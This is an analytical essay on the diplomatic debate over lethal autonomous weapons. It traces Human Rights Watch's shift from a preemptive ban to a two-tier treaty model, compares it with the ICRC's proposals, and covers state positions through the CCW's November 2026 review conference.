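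The preemptive ban and the 2020 treaty model have the same effect only if each weapon is either always under human control or never under it. For example, an operator might be able to set a munition to search one field for five minutes or a whole province for a day. On the short setting, a person may well control what it attacks, but on the long one nobody does. In 2016 Human Rights Watch rejected the argument that lawful use in a desert could justify a weapon that armies would probably use elsewhere. Under the 2020 model, the munition does not inherently lack human control, so a state may build and store it, and breaks the treaty only by using it without that control. Proving a violation requires finding out how the operator set the munition, and Human Rights Watch had once given that kind of difficulty as a reason to prefer a ban.

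The change was a real concession on weapons that are able to operate without control, because the February paper assigns weapons that "have the potential to be used without meaningful human control" to the regulated group. This rules out reading "by its nature" to include all such weapons, which would have made the new position consistent with the old one.

How much it matters depends on the regulations. In the same paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested that the treaty could permit only systems that operate within certain limits of time or area. If negotiators applied these limits to the weapon's design, and manufacturers built the munition so that it could not search for more than five minutes, it would be much less dangerous in a stockpile, at least until someone altered the software. If the limits were only instructions to the operator, the 2016 warning would apply in full.

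In 2018 Human Rights Watch rejected limits on where autonomous weapons could be used, partly because such limits would not protect the dignity of the people attacked. The proposed ban on targeting people now meets most of that objection. Human Rights Watch also feared that the weapons would spread to users with little regard for human life. The new model does less to address this concern, because it lets states keep producing the permitted weapons.

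The new treaty is stricter in other respects. The earlier ban would probably have allowed a border gun that fires at people under a soldier's close supervision, but the 2020 model forbids it. A weapon's legality now depends on what it attacks as well as on how much control people have over it.

### The change in vocabulary

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic did not present this as a change of position. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation* (2020), the press release for the October report, has "regulation" in its headline but opens by calling for "a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons", then lists positive obligations alongside the prohibitions. In it, Docherty asked governments for a "new international ban treaty", and the clinic described the Campaign as working to "pre-emptively ban" the weapons. It does not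 mention that Human Rights Watch had argued against regulation two years earlier. If Docherty still regarded a ban and a requirement of control as equivalent, she may have seen no change to announce. It may also have been convenient not to tell the 30 countries that had called for a ban that the request was now more complicated.

Human Rights Watch changed its wording gradually. In the press release for its first report, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged action before killer robots arrived. *Reviewing the Record* (2019), a list of its publications with the clinic, includes a 2015 title containing "preemption" and a 2016 title containing "preemptive ban". Its 2018 report still recommended a preemptive ban. By October 2020 it had dropped "preemptive" from its recommendations but kept "fully autonomous weapons". The next year the coalition, by then called Stop Killer Robots, wrote more plainly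 about regulation. Its leaflet *A Structure to Regulate Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) introduces the treaty's scope with the words "We are regulating systems that use sensors".

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems". It retains the general obligation, the prohibitions and the positive obligations, but now also calls the positive obligations "regulations". Its ban on targeting people omits the October 2020 qualification about "morally or legally unacceptable ways".

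Much of the 2025 report is about policing, which CCW delegates had largely left aside. Under human rights law, the police may use lethal force only if it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort to protect life. Human Rights Watch argued that a machine would struggle to judge whether someone was a threat and could not talk that person into giving up. A frightened person might also behave differently in front of a robot, which could then mistake the fear for aggression. Governments could use the weapons to intimidate protesters. Developing weapons that relied on AI would probably require mass surveillance, which could violate the right to privacy before anyone deployed them.

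The broader term doesn't fit some of these arguments well. Human Rights Watch now defines autonomous weapons systems broadly enough to include Iron Dome and Phalanx, which it lists among existing weapons with some autonomy. But it also argues that autonomous weapons systems would violate human dignity because they kill without understanding the value of a life. That objection made sense for machines that choose people to kill, but it hardly applies to one that shoots down rockets. The proposed treaty does distinguish between these two kinds of weapons, so the problem is with the wording more than the policy.

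In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the aim as a binding instrument that would "govern the use of autonomous weapons". The headline and summary of the organization's 12 November statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), contain neither "ban" nor "preemptive". This is weak evidence of a change in policy, since the 2025 report plainly calls for prohibitions, but it does show that Human Rights Watch no longer led with them.

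### The 2012 forecast

It had also become harder to describe a ban as "preemptive". The experts Human Rights Watch cited in 2012 expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. In its 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch cited AI experts who thought armies could have them in "years, not decades". In 2018, it wrote that the weapons did not exist yet.

By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Such drones had not been widely deployed. If the activists are right, the weapons appeared at least six years before the earliest date in the main forecast, and the experts who had expected them sooner were closer to the actual date.

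But they campaign for a treaty, and a weapon's ability to strike independently does not settle whether anyone had meaningful control over it. A soldier might send a drone towards a column of armoured vehicles he has just identified, leaving the drone to choose one of them in the last minute of its flight. The drone would be a fully autonomous weapon under the 2012 test, because it would select its target and attack without human input. It might not be one under the 2020 test, because the soldier knew what was there and the drone had little time or space to choose.

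## How did states and other organisations respond?

Few governments asked for a complete ban. Human Rights Watch listed 26 in July 2018 and 30 in August 2020, when it surveyed the positions of 97 countries. China was on both lists, although it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom were not on either list.

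Many more governments support a treaty of some kind. By September 2026, 130 had backed a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. The two totals measure different things, because a state can want binding rules without wanting to ban any weapon that existing law allows.

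### Support for prohibitions with regulations

In *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic examined states' proposals for a CCW meeting in September 2020. They found that states favouring new law generally wanted both prohibitions and regulations. The Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement proposed an instrument containing both. Chile wanted to ban weapons that people cannot control and weapons that make life-or-death decisions. Argentina asked for restrictions on self-learning, and Cuba asked for stricter rules for more autonomous and lethal weapons. At least 13 states objected to using autonomous weapons against people.

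Human Rights Watch and the clinic were measuring support for their own proposal, and they interpreted states' statements generously. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control". If a statement both stressed control and called for a binding instrument, Human Rights Watch counted it as implicit support for a legal obligation of control. It also counted the statement as support for a prohibition, because it still equated requiring control with a ban. It concluded that a majority of CCW parties agreed on the need for a treaty. Only 56 of the 125 parties took part in the meeting, so that majority must rest partly on group statements or on positions states had taken elsewhere.

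The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Austria still pressing for negotiations, as it had in 2020. Italy, which Human Rights Watch had quoted as calling human control "fundamental", hoped for "an agreed approach" but did not ask for a binding treaty. Russia, which had stayed away in 2020, said human control was important for complying with humanitarian law, but it rejected new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own form of control. A government can evidently accept human control and still reject a ban, so support for human control is poor evidence of support for a ban.

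The states that had wanted a ban do not seem to have regarded regulation as a retreat. Cuba, one of those 30 states, complained in September 2026 that the latest CCW text no longer included the "double approach" of prohibitions and restrictions. No speaker at that session asked for a ban alone or warned that regulation would make the weapons legitimate.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC, which attends the CCW as an observer, recommended new binding rules in May 2021. It proposed prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting all others. This proposal is close to the Human Rights Watch model but differs in the details.

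The ICRC's first prohibition would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, while Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control. Both tests would rule out a weapon that rewrites its own targeting criteria in the field. But predictability is only one of Docherty's components of control, so a weapon that behaved predictably but gave its operator no way to call off an attack might pass the ICRC's test and fail Human Rights Watch's. Engineers would probably find the ICRC's test easier to apply.

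The ICRC and Human Rights Watch proposed nearly identical prohibitions on targeting people. The ICRC was more specific about permitted weapons than Human Rights Watch, which had left most of the choices to negotiators. The ICRC suggested limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and using the weapons only where there are no civilians. It also wanted limits on duration, area and scale, and human supervisors able to intervene. A loitering munition that searched for vehicle engines over a road shared with civilians would clearly break these rules. Whether the Human Rights Watch model would allow it depends on how negotiators write the positive obligations.

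The ICRC thought specific rules should secure human control, and it did not propose an overarching duty like the general obligation that Human Rights Watch wanted. Its recommendations concern armed conflict, while Human Rights Watch wanted the treaty to cover policing too.

The ICRC published its position seven months after Human Rights Watch's October 2020 report, but the order of publication does not show that one led to the other. The ICRC had been working on the question for years, and shortly before the September 2020 meeting it had published a study of human control with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Docherty had drawn on the views of states and experts when she wrote the treaty elements, so some of the later agreement between her model and theirs was there from the start. Human Rights Watch wrote that states' proposals "echoed" its own, which shows that they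 were similar. A delegation's statement that the treaty elements were the reason for its proposal would be better evidence of influence.

### What "two-tier" came to mean

Diplomats called the combination of prohibitions and regulations the "two-tier approach", and governments with different aims adopted the label. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed to outlaw systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. This prohibition is narrow, because an army could argue that it does not cover a weapon whose workings no one understands if the weapon is under a named commander.

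A group of mostly Latin American states wanted a sixth protocol to the CCW that would ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles in 2023 that also contained prohibitions. These applied existing humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, for instance by forbidding weapons designed to attack civilians. Such a rule doesn't ban anything that was previously lawful, though it may be a useful reminder to designers.

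The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had to reconcile these versions. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, produced successive drafts over three years, and the group adopted a final report on 4 September 2026.

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the agreed elements in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The elements define a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, excluding weapons for which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the moment. Under these elements, states should keep the systems under a responsible human chain of command, set appropriate limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, and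 be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and people's tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily.

Several of these measures resemble Docherty's operational components of control, but they omit her two prohibitions and much of her technological component. Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted that the group had dropped earlier drafts' references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway also regretted the absence of a requirement that a human authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental last-minute changes.

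| | Human Rights Watch, 2020 | ICRC | Experts' report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | General duty to maintain it over the use of force | Aim of the specific rules | Needed for compliance with the law of armed conflict |
| Weapons beyond control or prediction | Ban | Ban | No new ban |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban | No new ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Positive obligations, with details left to negotiators | Limits on targets, time, area and situation, with supervision | Appropriate limits on targets, time, area and scale |
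| Legal form | Treaty | Treaty | Undecided |

Delegates disagreed about whether the result was two-tier. According to the United Nations transcript, France said it took a "double approach" with clear prohibitions, and Spain said all delegations had eventually come to support the two-tier structure, which had once been a priority for only some of them. Cuba said the group had removed that structure. Brazil thought the group had diluted the prohibitions, and that the text did not even recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC said the report mostly recalled general principles.

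These judgements are compatible if France and Spain were describing the text's structure and the others its content. A document that restates what the law forbids and then lists precautions has two tiers, but not the two that Human Rights Watch proposed. A state's support for a "two-tier approach" is therefore weak evidence of which weapons it would give up.

### The objections

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, the United States favoured a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology and military practice changed and could apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against Docherty's general obligation, which she had designed to outlast changes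 in technology.

Russia went further, saying it saw no convincing argument for any preventive restriction and claiming that the weapons already had large advantages for complying with humanitarian law. India did not reject an instrument outright, but wanted more time for deliberation and no obstacle to legitimate research. It also asked states to avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, and stigma was something the campaigners did want. Israel said less, stressing that the experts' report did not settle the nature of any future instrument and that states should read it that way.

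Some governments had practical doubts about a binding treaty. Singapore accepted that many would consider one the "gold standard", but said it would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and use the weapons did not join. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, Japan had asked for effective rules instead of legally binding ones.

The sceptics are more prominent in the negotiations than among all states. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that spoke most often at the experts' March 2026 session. Thirteen, or half, supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had declared no position. About two thirds of all states support one.

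### The choice of forum

Because the CCW decides by consensus, the eight could block a decision that everyone else supported. In *Areas of Alignment*, Human Rights Watch had advised states to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW's review conference in December 2021 did not agree to begin negotiations. It did not agree, and in 2022 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a treaty process outside the CCW, run either by willing states or through the UN General Assembly.

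The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each with between 156 and 164 votes in favour. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York that were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to move to negotiations. 日本時事新聞 names the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained. The number of votes in favour has hardly changed since 2023, but the United States, which voted for the resolution that year, voted against this one.

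The October 2026 text asked the CCW's own members to negotiate, and several supporters of a treaty wanted to keep the talks in Geneva. South Africa called for a negotiating mandate at the September meeting, but warned that spreading the discussion over several forums would deepen divisions. Russia, India and South Korea also opposed a parallel process. Panama was less patient and said that if the CCW would not negotiate, the experts should meet for at most five days a year and states should look at Article 8 of the convention, which provides for conferences to consider new protocols.

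The argument for staying in the CCW is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. If supporters negotiated elsewhere, they could write the prohibitions they wanted but would probably lose the United States and Russia. Both countries had agreed to the September text in the CCW, though the forum had produced no new prohibitions. Human Rights Watch counted on stigma to restrain states that stayed out of a new treaty. It is uncertain whether stigma would restrain them, but the consensus process had not produced a rule strong enough to be a good reason to stay.

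### The 2026 review conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, and the experts' mandate was about to expire. By early September, Automated Decision Research had counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. An ICRC delegate told the preparatory meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument.

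The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's meeting of the parties. They wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. A third proposal, for a new protocol by 2028, allowed 15 days of meetings a year.

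Halfway through the week, the campaign published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026) put the number at around 100 in the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. According to a Swissinfo report that the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, nearly 100 countries favour negotiating a binding "ban on fully autonomous weapons". Reuters described these countries as wanting binding rules to "regulate" weapons with varying degrees of autonomy. Neither description shows how many of these governments would accept the ban on targeting people.

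Procedure took up much of the week. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the parties never adopted the rules or an agenda. Farge reports that the parties argued for hours over a few words before finishing after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

They gave the experts until 2028 to produce an instrument, again by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The experts will also consider whether the law needs developing and recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the deadline matches the one in the third proposal, and the ten days of meetings a year match the American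 proposal.

This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which required the experts to formulate only the elements of an instrument. The parties endorsed the September elements, so the drafting begins from a text that contains neither of the prohibitions in the Human Rights Watch model. Even a binding protocol would omit them if it only codified those elements.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but acknowledged that it might fall short. According to ABC News, Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and the group's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but saw the large majority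 in favour as a strong signal.

The experts will next meet on 1 March 2027. Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, as Human Rights Watch had urged before the previous review conference.
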